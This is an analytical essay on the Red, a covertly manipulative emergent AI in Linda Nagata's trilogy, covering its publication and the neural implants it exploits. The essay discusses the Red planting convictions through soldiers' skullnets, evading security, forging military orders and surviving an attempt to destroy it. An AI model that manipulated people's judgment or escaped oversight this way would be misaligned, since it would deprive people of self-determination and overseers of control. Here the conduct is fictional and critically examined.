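# The Red, the manipulative emergent AI in Linda Nagata's trilogy

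## The three novels, their world and their narrator

The Red is a fictional artificial intelligence in three near-future military novels by the American writer Linda Nagata: *The Red: First Light* (2013), *The Trials* (2015) and *Going Dark* (2015). It runs unseen on networked computers around the world, which the novels call the Cloud, and it often works by influencing people, for instance by giving a soldier a hunch at the right moment. Nobody in the books knows for certain where it came from. The main character suspects that it is emergent, meaning that it arose from the interaction of many parts and nobody designed the whole. The trilogy should interest readers who care about AI because Nagata works out which devices a machine could use to steer a person who believes he is following his own judgment, and how many of those devices people might install for other reasons.

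### Publication

Nagata published the first book herself. In *The Red*, a blog post of 11 March, Nagata (2013) announced that the ebook was on sale from her own company, Mythic Island Press, and called it her first adult science fiction novel in ten years. A Lightspeed magazine column, *Book Reviews* (2016), wrongly dates the self-published novel to 2012. In February 2014 it reached the shortlist for the Nebula, an award that members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America nominate and vote for. It was the first self-published novel to be shortlisted. In *2013 Nebula Nominee*, Nagata (2014) gave this only as the consensus on Twitter and said she hadn't done the research, but Liptak states it as fact in *Mission Complete*, a later interview with her.

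After the nomination, Nagata's agent persuaded her to try a traditional publisher, and Saga Press, part of Simon & Schuster, bought the book and two sequels. Nagata took her own edition off the market once she signed, as she explains in a post marking the reissue on 30 June 2015 (Nagata, *The Red*, 2015). *The Trials* followed on 18 August (Simon & Schuster, *The Trials*, 2015), and *Going Dark* appeared the same year. Nagata told Liptak that the Saga text of the first book differs from hers only in small details. She said she began it as a stand-alone novel and decided on a trilogy as it neared completion.

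In February 2025 Nagata announced on *The Red*, her web page for the first novel, that the Saga editions had gone out of print and that the rights for North America and some other markets had returned to her. She put her own ebook editions back on sale, although Amazon was not yet selling them in North America.

### Shelley and the business of war

The narrator of all three books is James Shelley, a US Army lieutenant who is twenty-three when *First Light* begins. He commands a linked combat squad (LCS), an infantry unit whose soldiers are connected electronically to one another, to a drone and to remote handlers. The squad holds a small border fort in the Sahel, the belt of Africa just south of the Sahara.

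Shelley did not want to be a soldier. He first appeared as a civilian in Nagata's short story "Through Your Eyes", published in the April/May 2013 issue of the magazine *Asimov's*. According to Blough's review of that issue, *Asimov's*, Shelley is trying out prototype eye displays fitted by his cousin, a cybernetics engineer. He compares the experience to having God's vision, and he gets involved in a protest march. Nagata told Neal, in *The beauty of a good read*, that the novel grew from asking where his actions in the story might lead. In the novel he is in the army, and Publishers Weekly's *The Red* (2015) describes him as an anti-war protester who enlisted only to avoid prison. Shelley gives the same reason himself during the first patrol.

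Shelley hasn't changed his mind about the war either. In the opening chapter, which Nagata has posted on her site, he gives a newly arrived sergeant, Jaynie Vasquez, an orientation lecture on how a war gets invented. He tells her there always has to be one going on, because otherwise too many defense contractors would go out of business. He imagines the contractors in an online meeting, where one jokingly asks for a volunteer to host the next war, since the first rule is never to kill off your own taxpayers. Somebody suggests the Sahel, which has open terrain and a local leader, Ahab Matugo, who will do as a figurehead. A coin toss settles the sides, so China backs Matugo and an Arab alliance backs the status quo. The Americans have a war in Bolivia to finish first, but they promise to step in when the humanitarian situation demands it, without saying on whose behalf. By Shelley's figures,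 a combat robot costs ten million dollars, as much as forty fully qualified soldiers at 250,000 each.

Shelley presents the meeting as something he imagines, and his account of the coin toss is plainly satire, but the broad picture is Nagata's own premise for the novel's world. She described the setting to Liptak as perpetual low-level warfare under a government controlled by the extremely wealthy, some of them contractors whose business depends on war. In the novels, a person rich enough to bend governments is called a "dragon". While revising the book, Nagata read Lawrence Lessig's *Republic, Lost*, a study of money and influence in American government, and she told Neal that it seemed to support some of her extrapolations.

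Well before he has any reason to think of an AI, Shelley believes that people are secretly manipulating events. He suspects that some contractor finances the teenage insurgents he fights, and he repeats a rumor that Army intelligence broke up a similar scheme in Bolivia but someone shelved the investigation. This makes him quick to notice that someone may be using him. But he would also tend to see manipulation whether or not there was any, which is a reason to treat his later theories about the Red with some care.

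### What the equipment senses and what it changes

In *The Red*, Nagata then sends the squad out on patrol and introduces most of the technology as the soldiers use it. Some of it acts only on the body, such as the exoskeleton, a frame of titanium struts running along the legs, back and arms. Its microprocessors detect the soldier's movements and add power to them, so Shelley stands up effortlessly under an eighty-pound pack and a private jumps four meters backward out of danger. The movement data seem to be used only to run the rig itself. Exoskeletons can also walk dead soldiers back to a safe zone, which Shelley has seen and still dreams about.

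The drone, which the soldiers call their angel, watches from above with ordinary and infrared cameras. The army has compiled a census of everyone who lives within twenty-five kilometers of the fort, and the angel can use it to identify a person in poor light, from behind, at more than a kilometer. The squad sees the results on its visors, and the raw video goes to Guidance, the remote army staff who watch and direct the squad from offices in Frankfurt, Charleston and Sacramento. The angel has no access to a soldier's brain, but its identifications strongly influence whom the soldier regards as a stranger, and the squad moves in on strangers.

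Soldiers even share control of their weapons with an AI. When a boy opens fire on him, Shelley lines up a mark in his visor, and then the weapon's AI takes over the trigger and fires a single round, which hits the boy between the eyes. Vasquez looks at the body and compliments the AI.

A second short story, "Codename: Delphi", published in the magazine *Lightspeed* in 2014, shows Guidance in more detail. It follows Karin Larsen, a civilian who became a handler to pay off a student loan and speaks to soldiers under the name Delphi. She sits five thousand miles from the fighting in front of a curved screen, with a color-coded group of windows for each officer in her care. She has three officers on the night of the story, and takes on Shelley as a fourth when a colleague walks out in the middle of a battle. Her screen shows live video, each soldier's position and physical stress, the ammunition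 left in a weapon, and running reports from a battle AI. She can draw a line on a lieutenant's visor to mark a tripwire, or push a picture into a soldier's view. But she can't make Shelley obey, and he refuses when she advises him to retreat. In an interview for Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, Nagata called the handler an adviser who is always peripheral to the soldier's decisions, and said the arrangement depends on reliable and secure lines of communication.

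Shelley has an overlay, a device that the rest of his squad at the fort doesn't appear to have. It consists of a display that he wears in his eyes like contact lenses, tiny audio buds in his ears and an antenna tattooed along his jaw. It records what he sees and hears, and it can put text, maps and images into his field of view. In the war zone it connects only to Guidance, which receives everything, including what he says when his helmet is off. According to Simon & Schuster's *The Red* (2015), the squad's experiences are also feeding a reality television show without the soldiers' knowledge.

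The skullcap is the most invasive piece of equipment. It looks like an athlete's cap and works with microscopic beads implanted in the brain tissue of every LCS soldier. In *The Trials* (Nagata, 2015), Shelley explains that some of the beads are chemical sensors that report on the state of the brain, while others trigger the production of neurochemicals. The cap switches them on and off to alter how the soldier feels. It also picks up deliberate thoughts. On patrol, Shelley pictures a red light, and the warning appears on every visor in the squad. He concentrates on a practiced phrase, "a feeling", and the cap passes it to Delphi.

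After the boy's death, the cap alters Shelley's mood. He can't feel this directly, but he knows the cap must be stimulating his brain to distance him from what has just happened. Back at the fort at sunrise, he tries to feel guilt or remorse over three dead teenagers but feels none, which he attributes to Guidance.

It is less clear than that line suggests who controls these adjustments. Green Man Review's *Linda Nagata's The Red* says Guidance can manipulate both emotion and pain through the caps. Barnes & Noble's *The Red* compares them to a constant drip of antidepressant that helps each soldier keep a mental balance, which sounds more like a medical aid than a control. In *The Trials*, Shelley attributes the routine work to a simple AI inside the device that monitors and stabilizes the brain. These accounts are compatible if the army sets the policy and the software carries it out minute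 by minute, and none of them gives the soldier control over the adjustments.

By the second book, *The Trials*, Shelley has a skullnet instead, a permanent version made of sensor threads implanted on his skull. An icon in his overlay lights up when it is active. This happens when the title of a video reminds him of the deaths of people he loved and his hands begin to shake. The AI guides him toward calm without his asking. In *Going Dark*, one person can also use the skullnets to change the state of consciousness of several others from across a room. When Shelley mutters a command, the overlays pass it on and the skullnets wake all the sleeping soldiers at the same instant, fully alert.

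### A channel the army had already built

Together, these devices give the army a two-way connection to a soldier's brain. The army receives information about the brain and everything the soldier sees and hears, and it can send images and change the soldier's mood. All of this existed before anyone in the squad suspected an outside intelligence, and each part had a sensible justification, usually that it kept soldiers alive or sane. To reach Shelley's mind, the Red only needed access to the connection the army was already using every night.

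The connection also gets harder to remove as the books go on. Soldiers once had to hand in their skullcaps before going on leave, but by *The Trials* the army has dropped that rule. When a prosecutor asks the judge to ban the caps in court, arguing that they interfere with self-determination, Shelley replies that they don't work that way and that taking them away would endanger his soldiers' mental health. His own skullnet has no off switch, so a ban would require surgery. In *Going Dark* every member of his new squad has both a skullnet and an overlay, the equipment that once made Vasquez ask whether Shelley was "cyborged".

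Shelley is defending the caps against a real prejudice. Outsiders think of LCS soldiers as automatons run by their handlers, and the squad's own lawyers want to use that idea as a defense. His soldiers reject it angrily, and their behavior is decent evidence against it, since they argue, refuse advice, and turn down a legal strategy that might save their lives. But Shelley also believes that the Red has hacked into his head and rewritten the plot of his life. If he is right, the prosecutor has a point about what the hardware could do, even if she is wrong about what the army does with it.

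Routine data collection also defeats the safeguards. While Shelley is in jail awaiting trial, he is supposed to have no network connection because Guidance is worried about a hack, yet Guidance links to his overlay at least once a day to collect the recordings. When his uncle, who is one of his lawyers, realizes this and wants to report it, Shelley begs him not to. He is afraid the army would take out the skullnet and the overlay, and he insists he would not be better off without them.

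### What the narrator can know

Nagata tells the story in the first person and the present tense. As Green Man Review points out, readers see, hear and know only what Shelley does, as it happens. They have no direct access to the thoughts of the Red or the other characters. Nagata told Lightspeed that she wrote "Codename: Delphi" partly because she had never been able to get inside Delphi's head in the novel.

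Because of this choice of narration, the Red never gets a chapter to explain itself, and no older Shelley looks back to point out which of his decisions were his own. Readers learn about the Red's nature and aims only through what characters infer or pass on. The Publishers Weekly review, for example, mentions a spontaneously generated web intelligence only as something Shelley suspects.

The narrator's mind is also part of the equipment. An ordinary unreliable narrator lies, forgets or fools himself, but Shelley seems honest and often notices that something is missing, as he does with the guilt. He can notice a missing emotion because he knows he ought to have it, but an added conviction would be much harder to spot because it would feel like any other thought. His soldiers call him King David because of his sudden certainties of danger, which he narrates in exactly the same voice as his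 remarks about the heat.

Even the form of the first novel raises the question of who is arranging the material. Its first part is headed "Linked Combat Squad, Episode 1: Dark Patrol", and *Linked Combat Squad* turns out to be a television show that a filmmaker edits together from Shelley's recordings and other footage. Shelley's thoughts seem to reach the reader directly, but they appear under the title of someone else's version of his life.

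By *The Trials*, Shelley, like the reader, can't be sure whether his actions are his own or the Red's. When he lets slip to his uncle that Guidance still collects his recordings, he immediately wonders why he mentioned it. It could have been carelessness or the Red's influence, although he thinks the Red has been inactive in his head for months. He tells himself that the uploads are just an automated process, but he cannot check.

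## First Light: secret warnings and an attempt to destroy their source

At the start of *First Light*, Shelley has hunches that turn out to be right, and his soldiers have learned to act on them. He doesn't suspect that a machine is behind them. He tells Vasquez that nobody has died under his command in nine months. One of these hunches comes on the opening patrol, and it shows how little the Red would have to do to steer him.

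### The warning at the outcrop

The squad is crossing flat country in grass almost as high as a soldier's head, toward one of the district's few rocky outcrops. Shelley suddenly feels what Nagata calls "a heart-pounding, muscle-tensing certainty" that something bad is near. He signals the squad and everyone freezes. Delphi, his handler, asks what he has noticed, and he can tell her only that it's a feeling. The drone has found nothing, but she brings it in closer. Shelley whispers that the enemy is in the high ground. He checks the infrared picture and sees only his own soldiers and dogs.

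Then a dog growls and refuses to go any nearer. As the soldiers close in, Delphi finally spots a gray smudge among the rocks. It is a fighter in a hooded suit whose coating mimics the temperature of the stone. When the drone's AI sharpens the image, Shelley sees an arm drawn back to throw a grenade. He shouts to Private Yafiah Yeboah to fall back, then shoots the grenade out of the air. The squad kills three attackers and takes no casualties.

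If something outside the squad caused the hunch, it would need to know about the ambush and have a way into Shelley's equipment. His only permitted link from the war zone runs to Guidance, so the intruder would have to use that link or open one the army didn't know about. It would also have to frighten him, which should be easy with a skullcap that already alters his mood every night. The message could be tiny, because if Shelley became afraid just as he was looking at the only high ground nearby, he would work out the rest himself and the conclusion would feel like his own.

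After that, people decide how to respond. The soldiers stop because Shelley has been right before. Delphi dislikes his feelings because she can't explain them, but she has been with him twice when he sensed an ambush, so she doesn't argue. Each success makes the next hunch easier to obey. The feeling is a nudge, which makes a choice more likely without forcing it. Shelley could ignore it, but that would be foolish given how often he has been right.

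A conversation a few minutes later suggests one way something could have known what the drone had missed. Shelley stops Jalal, a local gravedigger whom the army pays to bury enemy dead, and Jalal says an uncle has called his mother with news of twelve soldiers coming from the north. Shelley imagines Army intelligence scrambling to find them. Nagata doesn't link the call to Shelley's hunches in this chapter, but it means that people in the district were passing on military information that Guidance didn't have, so anything able to listen in on private calls could have known more than the army did.

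### Luck, instinct, God or an intruder

Luck could explain the warnings at this point in the story. Before the squad leaves the fort, Shelley warns that things have been too quiet and that they're due, a prediction that eventually comes true for anyone who patrols hostile country every night. To rule out luck, readers would need to know how often he had been wrong, and the opening chapter doesn't mention any false alarms. The blurb from Mythic Island Press calls his sense of danger "flawless", and Far Beyond Reality's *The Red by Linda Nagata* describes the premonitions as inexplicable but always accurate. If they are always accurate, luck becomes a less likely explanation with each warning.

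Instinct explains the scene better. Shelley has already served a combat tour in Bolivia, and any infantry officer would be wary of high ground. The dog seems to confirm that there is something to sense, although Shelley's posture alerts her before she sniffs the air, which weakens the evidence. But Shelley is very certain for someone with so little information. He can't see far through the grass, and his helmet is filtering out its rustling. People do pick up cues without noticing them, so none of this rules instinct out.

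Specialist Matthew Ransom, the squad's most devout member, tells Vasquez that God sometimes whispers in Shelley's ear, and that Shelley is King David, beloved of God, whom Saul dares not touch and Goliath's bullets can't hit. Yeboah tells her not to worry about Ransom, who is "kind of crazy" but good in the field. Ransom's theory fits the facts known so far, including the warnings' accuracy, the lack of any visible source, and Shelley's feeling of having been told something. But it would fit just as well if the squad had lost someone that night, since God might have had reasons for that too.

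Vasquez has a different objection to the nickname. She says she would have sworn the squad was Goliath, and she has a point, since five soldiers in powered armor are about to kill three badly equipped teenagers. Shelley doesn't really know the Bible story and starts to look it up, but Private Dubey Lin, who hardly ever speaks, answers first, "King David played his own game", and adds that David didn't lose. This is ironic as a description of Shelley, because the main thing he can't find out is whose game he is playing. The biblical story also supports a darker reading that Ransom doesn't mention, since God chooses David as a boy for a purpose David had no part in deciding.

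When Liptak asked about the book's religious language, and whether people would come to see AI systems as a sort of deity, Nagata answered, "Some might. Who knows?" She said she wanted to reflect religion's place in American life. Shelley comes from an agnostic family and has never had much time for belief, but he now serves alongside believers, and despite his cynicism he wants answers too. Nagata was explaining why soldiers like Ransom would turn to God, without endorsing the idea that the Red is a god. Lightspeed's review column goes further, calling the book a novel about faith and religion in the trappings of hard science fiction.

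Shelley himself begins to suspect an intruder only after he has been badly hurt. He loses both legs in an attack that, according to Lightspeed, he seemed to know was coming, and the army gives him robotic replacements through an experimental program. According to Publishers Weekly's review of Nagata's novel, he soon starts to believe that someone or something is feeding him hunches through his satellite downlink. The injury counts against seeing the voice as a guardian, although the warning may have come too late, or Shelley may have been unable to act on it. Lightspeed suggests that the Red has selected him for its larger plans and is putting him through trials, in which case it may never have aimed to keep him unharmed. That is a reviewer's inference, but it shows how little helpful warnings reveal about the sender's motive.

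Far Beyond Reality quotes the passage in which Shelley, knowing that someone can get inside his head, asks, "Am I haunted by a hacker? Or is it God?" He is dimly aware of panic, but the skullnet shuts it away while he watches the device's icon glow. He imagines his real self at the bottom of a pit, screaming. Fear would normally push a person to find out who was interfering with his brain, but the equipment that the intruder may be using is also suppressing Shelley's fear.

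A human hacker and an AI would use the same route, so Shelley can't tell from his experience alone which is behind the warnings. A hacker would need a reason to watch over one lieutenant in the Sahel night after night without asking for anything. This is only weak evidence against a human, since Shelley already thinks rich people secretly arrange wars.

### What the army can establish

Shelley's superiors investigate. According to *Someone to watch over us* (Nicoll, 2015), they find that someone has subverted the implants and is using them to send Shelley messages of which he isn't consciously aware. He feels the fear but doesn't realize that someone sent it.

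The army was unusually well placed to discover this much because Guidance already had Shelley's recordings, including the moment on patrol when he reported his hunch to Delphi. Investigators could compare the time of each warning with what the drone and the squad had detected by then. If the warnings were repeatedly correct and came before any evidence, investigators would have grounds to examine the implants.

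The finding rules out luck and instinct as explanations, at least for the hunches that investigators could trace to the device, and makes Ransom's explanation, God, unnecessary. It doesn't identify the intruder. Nicoll describes the suspect as "conjectural software" that may or may not be intelligent, though he is sure that it has goals and can make and carry out plans. In his account, people have lost track of all the code running in the Cloud, so nobody can look the program up. He writes that Shelley is an important chess piece on the Red's board, but far from the only one.

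### The name and the anomalies

Nagata (2019) explains the name in *A Vignette From the Story World of The Red*, a short fictional piece outside the trilogy. She wrote it for a strategy paper on future risks to government, to which several writers contributed fiction, and posted it on her blog because the paper was never published. In the vignette, elite soldiers with neural modifications are among the first to suspect the AI. They call it the Red because they believe it can eventually "bleed through" any level of security.

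The name "the Red" predates both its explanation and Shelley's story. In a Lightspeed interview about her short story "Nightside on Callisto", Nagata said she came up with the Red while writing the story, in which four elderly women soldiers face it on a moon of Jupiter. Nagata described the Red as an extension of current trends and was pleased that she had kept it out of sight, so that readers see only its influence. By then she had started a file on a possible novel but had other projects to finish first.

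The vignette is also the clearest account of how officials infer the Red's existence. Some time after Coma Day, the President has called an emergency meeting of the National Security Council. A known dissident walked into the secret facility holding the engineer who built the bombs, killed him in an interrogation room and then apparently committed suicide. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doesn't yet know how the killer got in, but has a gut feeling that this is another "anomaly", the chairman's tactful word for an event involving the AI.

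The President asks whether she is supposed to believe in self-aware cyber ghosts. Her ethicist replies that self-awareness isn't required, since complex adaptive algorithms could plausibly account for what people attribute to the Red. The officials try to work out a motive. The engineer had no secrets left to protect, because interrogators had already extracted them. Revenge would have had no propaganda value, because the government had never announced that it was holding him. Perhaps it was a warning, or a chance to improve security. The President concludes that the Red may have several goals and that they may never learn any of them.

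This is a fairly weak argument for an AI. A foreign intelligence service might also get a killer into a secure building, and any sufficiently strange event can be called an "anomaly". Nobody at the table describes an event that would count against the theory. Nagata does write that abundant evidence exists and that much of it is classified. The best evidence is probably the kind found in Shelley's head, where investigators could show that someone had tampered with a particular device. The anomalies might show that the same intruder was active elsewhere, but only if someone could trace the method, and the chairman can't.

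Theories about the Red's origin are no firmer. The vignette suggests that it may have been a surreptitious marketing AI or a contractor's hacking program that searched for hidden back doors in security systems. In *The Trials*, Shelley repeats a version that combines the two, a marketing AI with a contractor's all-access pass. The combination makes sense because the hunches require both a way past the army's security and a good model of the person receiving them. That model might come from advertising because, according to a line from the first novel on Goodreads' *First Light Quotes*, the most complex programs in existence are used for consumer analysis and watch every aspect of people's lives.

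### Coma Day

Just before the middle of *First Light*, Shelley has orders to meet Thelma Sheridan, a defense contractor and one of the dragons. She tells him that a force that interferes in human affairs is using him, for a purpose that remains unclear. "We built its house, when we built the Cloud," she says. She believes it watches and manipulates every conflict and every transaction, and that it does not have "our best interests in mind".

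The first part of this is well founded, since something is using Shelley. Her claim about its interests goes beyond the evidence, because the interference Shelley knows most about has kept his soldiers alive. It's also unclear who Sheridan means by "our". The dragons are used to being the ones who secretly influence governments, and an unseen rival that can interfere in any transaction threatens them in a way it doesn't threaten a private in the Sahel.

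Sheridan decides to destroy the Red. On what becomes known as Coma Day, seven improvised nuclear devices wipe out data exchanges across the United States. Lightspeed describes the attack as a dragon's strike against the Red that targets communications networks.

Her choice of target has some logic. Networks pass traffic to one another at data exchanges, so an attack on one disconnects many more computers than it destroys. If the Red is emergent and depends on the interaction of many parts, an attacker might hope to kill it by separating those parts, even if most of the machines survived.

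The attempt to destroy the Red fails, and a rough calculation suggests why. Shelley says the Red runs on a million servers. Suppose, for illustration, that it keeps each piece of itself on ten of them, chosen at random, and that an attacker destroys a third of all the servers at once. The chance that any given piece loses all ten copies is about (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,000. Seven bombs in one country would presumably destroy far less than a third. Cutting the links between the surviving servers helps only until the links are repaired, and people who depend on the Cloud have every reason to repair them. In the vignette, the Vice President still wants to eliminate the Red. The National Security Advisor replies that this was the real agenda behind Coma Day, and that nobody can get rid of the Red now without tearing down the Cloud and civilization with it.

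The attempt kills tens of thousands of people, according to Reactor's review *Apocalypse Squad* (2015). In the passage on Goodreads, Shelley says only that "so many people are dead", and thinks how close his girlfriend Lissa came to being one of them in San Diego. The economy also collapses. Months later, in *The Trials*, travel and communication are still difficult and the country is still under a state of emergency. Reactor's review mentions the empty parking lots and office buildings in the background.

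In the hours after the explosions, searchers found more bombs in other cities, set to go off if anyone disturbed them. Only codes held in Black Cross, an underground facility left over from the Cold War, could disarm them. The army sent Shelley's squad to get the codes, and the squad succeeded.

### Did it have to be nuclear?

Nicoll found the villain's tactics "needlessly dramatic" and likely to lead to the kind of congressional investigations that go badly off course. He thought she could have achieved the same goals "less unsubtly".

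Surprise would have helped an attack on the Red, but it didn't require nuclear weapons. Anyone who tried to remove the Red quietly would need engineers, orders and meetings. Much of that coordination would happen over the network the Red inhabits, and the Red might influence some of the people involved through hunches. A single physical blow would give it the least time to react. But teams with ordinary explosives could have hit the same seven buildings within the same hour and left the cities standing. Sheridan might answer that seven raids need more people than seven bombs, and so offer more chances for a leak. The extra bombs are still hard to explain as weapons against software. Bombs that explode when someone tries to move them look more like a way to hold a government hostage. Nicoll's objection holds up, and he could have pressed it harder, because the plan was both excessive and too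 small to work.

He also joked that the ratings must have been great. Ratings matter in this story, and characters speculate that the Red may be using the reality show about Shelley's squad to influence its millions of viewers. If so, the Red would have a use for a spectacular villain. But Nagata doesn't develop the idea much in the first book. It would explain why the attack makes good television, but not why Sheridan chose it.

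The story better explains why Sheridan didn't worry about the congressional investigations. The very rich control the government in this world, and Nagata told Neal that influence peddling is always in the background. In the Goodreads passage, Shelley blames decades of public silence for letting wealth pile up with people like Sheridan, until they believed they could buy anything, "even innocence". Officials shelter Sheridan from prosecution, so she very nearly does buy innocence, and she was right not to worry about Congress.

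She hasn't allowed for a few soldiers who won't accept it. Shelley's commander, Colonel Kendrick, leads the squad on an unauthorized mission, code-named First Light, to seize Sheridan and take her to stand trial in a foreign court. Kendrick and Ransom die on the mission. A mercenary kidnaps Lissa to pressure Shelley, and Lissa is killed too. The seven surviving soldiers then voluntarily fly home to face a court-martial.

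## The Trials and Going Dark: doubt, service and error

*The Trials* begins in a federal courthouse in Washington, five months after the squad flies home. Shelley lists the charges as conspiracy, murder, aggravated assault, robbery and kidnapping, though Lightspeed's column says the soldiers are on trial for treason. They did everything on Shelley's list, and their own equipment recorded it. Shelley plans to argue that they were keeping their oath to defend the Constitution against domestic enemies, so that the court will have to ask who sheltered Thelma Sheridan.

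The squad turns down a plea of not being mentally responsible, which would have blamed Colonel Kendrick for controlling them through their skullcaps. Shelley half believes that the Red controlled him in a similar way, but he has to insist in public that his mind was his own. He thinks that if the prosecutor learned the Red had been in his head, she could have him declared incompetent, extend the diagnosis to his squad and send them all to a psychiatric ward without a trial.

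The recordings in the case prove what Shelley did but not what made him do it. He also checks his soldiers with FaceValue, an app that looks for signs of lying in faces and voices, and finds no deceit and no real doubt. But a person with an implanted conviction would be sincere, and so would pass.

After the court-martial, the president pardons the squad because the public overwhelmingly supports it, according to Publishers Weekly's review of the Simon & Schuster edition. The reality show probably helped. Shelley watches a news clip of tens of thousands of people on the National Mall demanding his release, and wonders whether something in the latest episode brought them there. The Red may also have played a part, but a popular show about brave soldiers could win them sympathy without an AI's help.

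The voice that used to warn him of ambushes has gone quiet. Browning's *The Trials by Linda Nagata* describes him as apparently forsaken, wondering in jail how much of what happened was his own doing. The silence there doesn't prove much, since a cell has no ambushes to warn him about. But assassins come after him once he is free, and according to the Publishers Weekly reviewer, the Red no longer appears to be protecting him. It may have finished with him, or it may be using some method that doesn't feel like a hunch.

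### Why introspection can't settle it

Shelley never sets his problem out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. To judge whether a choice was his own, he has to consult his feelings about it, such as how sure he was and whether anything seemed to come from outside.
2. The Red can reach the skullnet, and the skullnet can change his feelings.
3. So the Red could cause a choice and also make the choice feel like his.
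4. He would then have the same feeling whether or not the Red had interfered, so the feeling can't tell him which happened.

I think the argument works, but it proves less than Shelley sometimes fears.

It shows only that Shelley can't tell by looking inward whether the Red made a particular choice for him. Evidence from outside his head still counts. Kendrick picked everyone in the squad for traits that included a strong sense of justice and loyalty to the group. People like that might well have gone after Sheridan without any interference, and Shelley was protesting against the powerful before anyone wired his brain. But the Red could have picked him for the same reasons.

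### Whether it matters

After the pardon, the private organization behind the First Light mission recruits the squad to find the remaining nuclear warheads. The search takes them across the country and over the Atlantic, and Shelley into orbit. Simon & Schuster asks in its synopsis whether it matters who is making Shelley's choices when millions of lives are at stake. Browning sees Shelley as a patriot first, so that when he faces a nuclear threat, he asks only what the right thing to do is.

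That is a good answer for the bombs, because a warhead would kill the same number of people whoever gave Shelley the idea of looking for it. But in orbit he also puts an old dragon, Eduard Semak, into an escape capsule and drops him toward Earth, knowing that he won't survive reentry. He kidnaps Carl Vanda, who hired the mercenary who took Lissa, and Vanda never sees daylight again. Whether those deaths were necessary is a matter of judgment, and the Red could have influenced Shelley's judgment.

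It matters even more for the next mission. Shelley can check a warhead once he has found it, but he has to decide whether to go before he can check anything, so he must rely on whoever sent him.

### Managed chaos

One theory in *The Trials* is that the Red lets the world become unstable, rather than trying to bring about peace, because instability creates openings for social experiments and for adventure games with real casualties. In a passage that Browning quotes without naming the speaker, someone tells Shelley that many people are like him and want a chance to be a hero. The theory holds that this is "managed chaos", in which the Red limits every conflict and nobody gets to destroy the world.

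This would explain why an AI that can warn a lieutenant about a grenade doesn't stop the war he is fighting. It also suggests how the Red could use Shelley without altering his feelings. If he already wants to save people, the Red only has to put him near people in danger.

It is hard to tell what the theory rules out. If Coma Day fell within the limit, the limit must be very high. In *Going Dark*, a soldier called Rosanna Roman remembers a sudden war in Korea that ended after four and a half hours. Her commander believes it was a few minutes from going nuclear. A believer in managed chaos would credit the moderator, while a skeptic would credit the diplomats or luck. Only the end of the world would clearly refute the theory. It is also a flattering thing to tell a man who has just lost most of the people he loved, because it makes his suffering part of a design.

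### The dead soldiers

At the end of *The Trials*, the US Navy shoots down the spaceplane bringing Shelley home. Major William Kanoa pulls him out of the Pacific and offers him a place in Existential Threat Management (ETM), a secret force whose missions the Red selects. *Going Dark* begins eighteen months later, with Shelley commanding a squad of eight, himself included, who are all officially dead. They operate from a mothballed army base in Texas, using forged orders and false identities, and the army doesn't know they exist. A navy submarine takes them to the Arctic because its crew believes they are an authorized unit.

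Kanoa gave Shelley a choice, and Shelley sometimes finds that hard to forgive. The others chose too. Most of them saw terrible things on or after Coma Day, and they want to prevent the next catastrophe so badly that they let their families think they are dead.

Shelley works for the Red but doesn't trust it. When a new recruit, Alex Tran, jokes that its backing makes them superheroes, Shelley tells him in front of everyone never to trust it. He says that it isn't all-knowing and that its concern for them is limited. He also points out that it wouldn't need to send soldiers if it could control the situation. Tran replies, correctly, that they couldn't operate without it, and Shelley soon discovers how much he has been relying on it himself.

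### The Arctic raid

The target is Deep Winter Sigil, an oil-drilling platform locked in the ice 370 kilometers from the North Pole. Its laboratories have such tight security that even the Red can't see inside, so the squad assumes they hide something dangerous. The squad has raided two other sites on similar grounds in recent months, and both turned out to be drug labs.

The assumption is weak because people also hide things to make money. Suppose every weapons lab hides this well and only one ordinary lab in twenty does, but there are a thousand ordinary labs for each weapons lab. Then only one in fifty-one of the well-hidden labs would be making weapons. If the weapon were a plague that could kill billions, that chance might still justify a look, provided looking did little harm.

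This time it does a great deal of harm. Mercenaries detect the squad on the ice and wound three of its members. Their commander, Vincent Glover, murders eleven of the twelve civilians on the platform, takes the last one, a microbiologist called Toni Parris, and flies off with her cultures. Shelley brings the helicopter down, chases the survivors on foot and rescues Parris. She tells him the cultures are a possible treatment for degenerative brain diseases. There is no weapon, but Parris admits to working out there to dodge the rules on synthetic organisms, so Publishers Weekly's review of Nagata's novel isn't quite right to say the raid finds no evidence of illegal activity.

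Shelley blames the squad for the deaths. Glover already had a buyer and might have turned on the scientists anyway, but the raid certainly provoked him. Then a Chinese fighter destroys the helicopter carrying the squad out, probably to cover up a link to Glover. Canada, Denmark and Russia send their own aircraft, and by the time Shelley is on his way home, his pilot hears reports of a growing air war.

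### Knowing and shooting anyway

The raid also changes the problem of Shelley's will, because recognizing the Red's influence doesn't stop him from acting on it. As Glover's helicopter prepares to leave, the skullnet icon lights up in Shelley's overlay and he becomes certain he has to stop it. Kanoa reminds him that the pilot is a civilian. Shelley stands up on a block of ice, in full view of anyone left on the platform, and fires. The squad calls this "operating", which means acting while the Red is pushing its agenda inside a soldier's head, and Shelley has no doubt that he is doing it. When the icon fades, his confidence fades too and his hands start to shake.

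For a few seconds on the ice, Shelley wants to take the shot. This is worse than being forced to do things against his will, which is how Barnes & Noble's *The Red Trilogy Offers a Thrilling Hybrid of Military Action* describes the Red's influence. In *The Trials* he thought his problem was that he couldn't detect the influence, but on the ice he detects it immediately and still doesn't resist.

The icon is an imperfect detector anyway. It lit up earlier the same day when a slamming hatch startled him and the skullnet calmed him down, so it shows that the device is active but not who is using it. The Red can also reach the overlay that displays the icon. A better test comes by accident on the flight back, when everyone in the helicopter feels the same dread at once, just before Kanoa reports the Chinese fighter. Instinct could explain one soldier's hunch, but it is unlikely to give a whole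 squad the same hunch at the same moment.

Kanoa also has access to the soldiers' heads. When Shelley worries about the next stop, Kanoa says they should adjust his settings. Shelley asks whether Kanoa and the medical staff really sit down and change who the soldiers are, and Kanoa changes the subject.

### Neglect or sabotage

Several things go wrong on the raid that the Red normally handles. Nobody has warned the squad about the helicopter on the platform, although Kanoa finds its flight plan within seven minutes of being asked. The squad appears in a satellite image that would usually not show it. The forged order meant to let the squad's aircraft refuel fails, but a new one works after the Chinese attack. Kanoa says the fighter forced the Red to revisit the mission.

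All of this could simply be neglect by a system with too much to do. Shelley has begun to suspect instead that the Red has several aspects that don't always agree. The Publishers Weekly reviewer suggests that either the Red has become erratic or other AIs with different goals have evolved.

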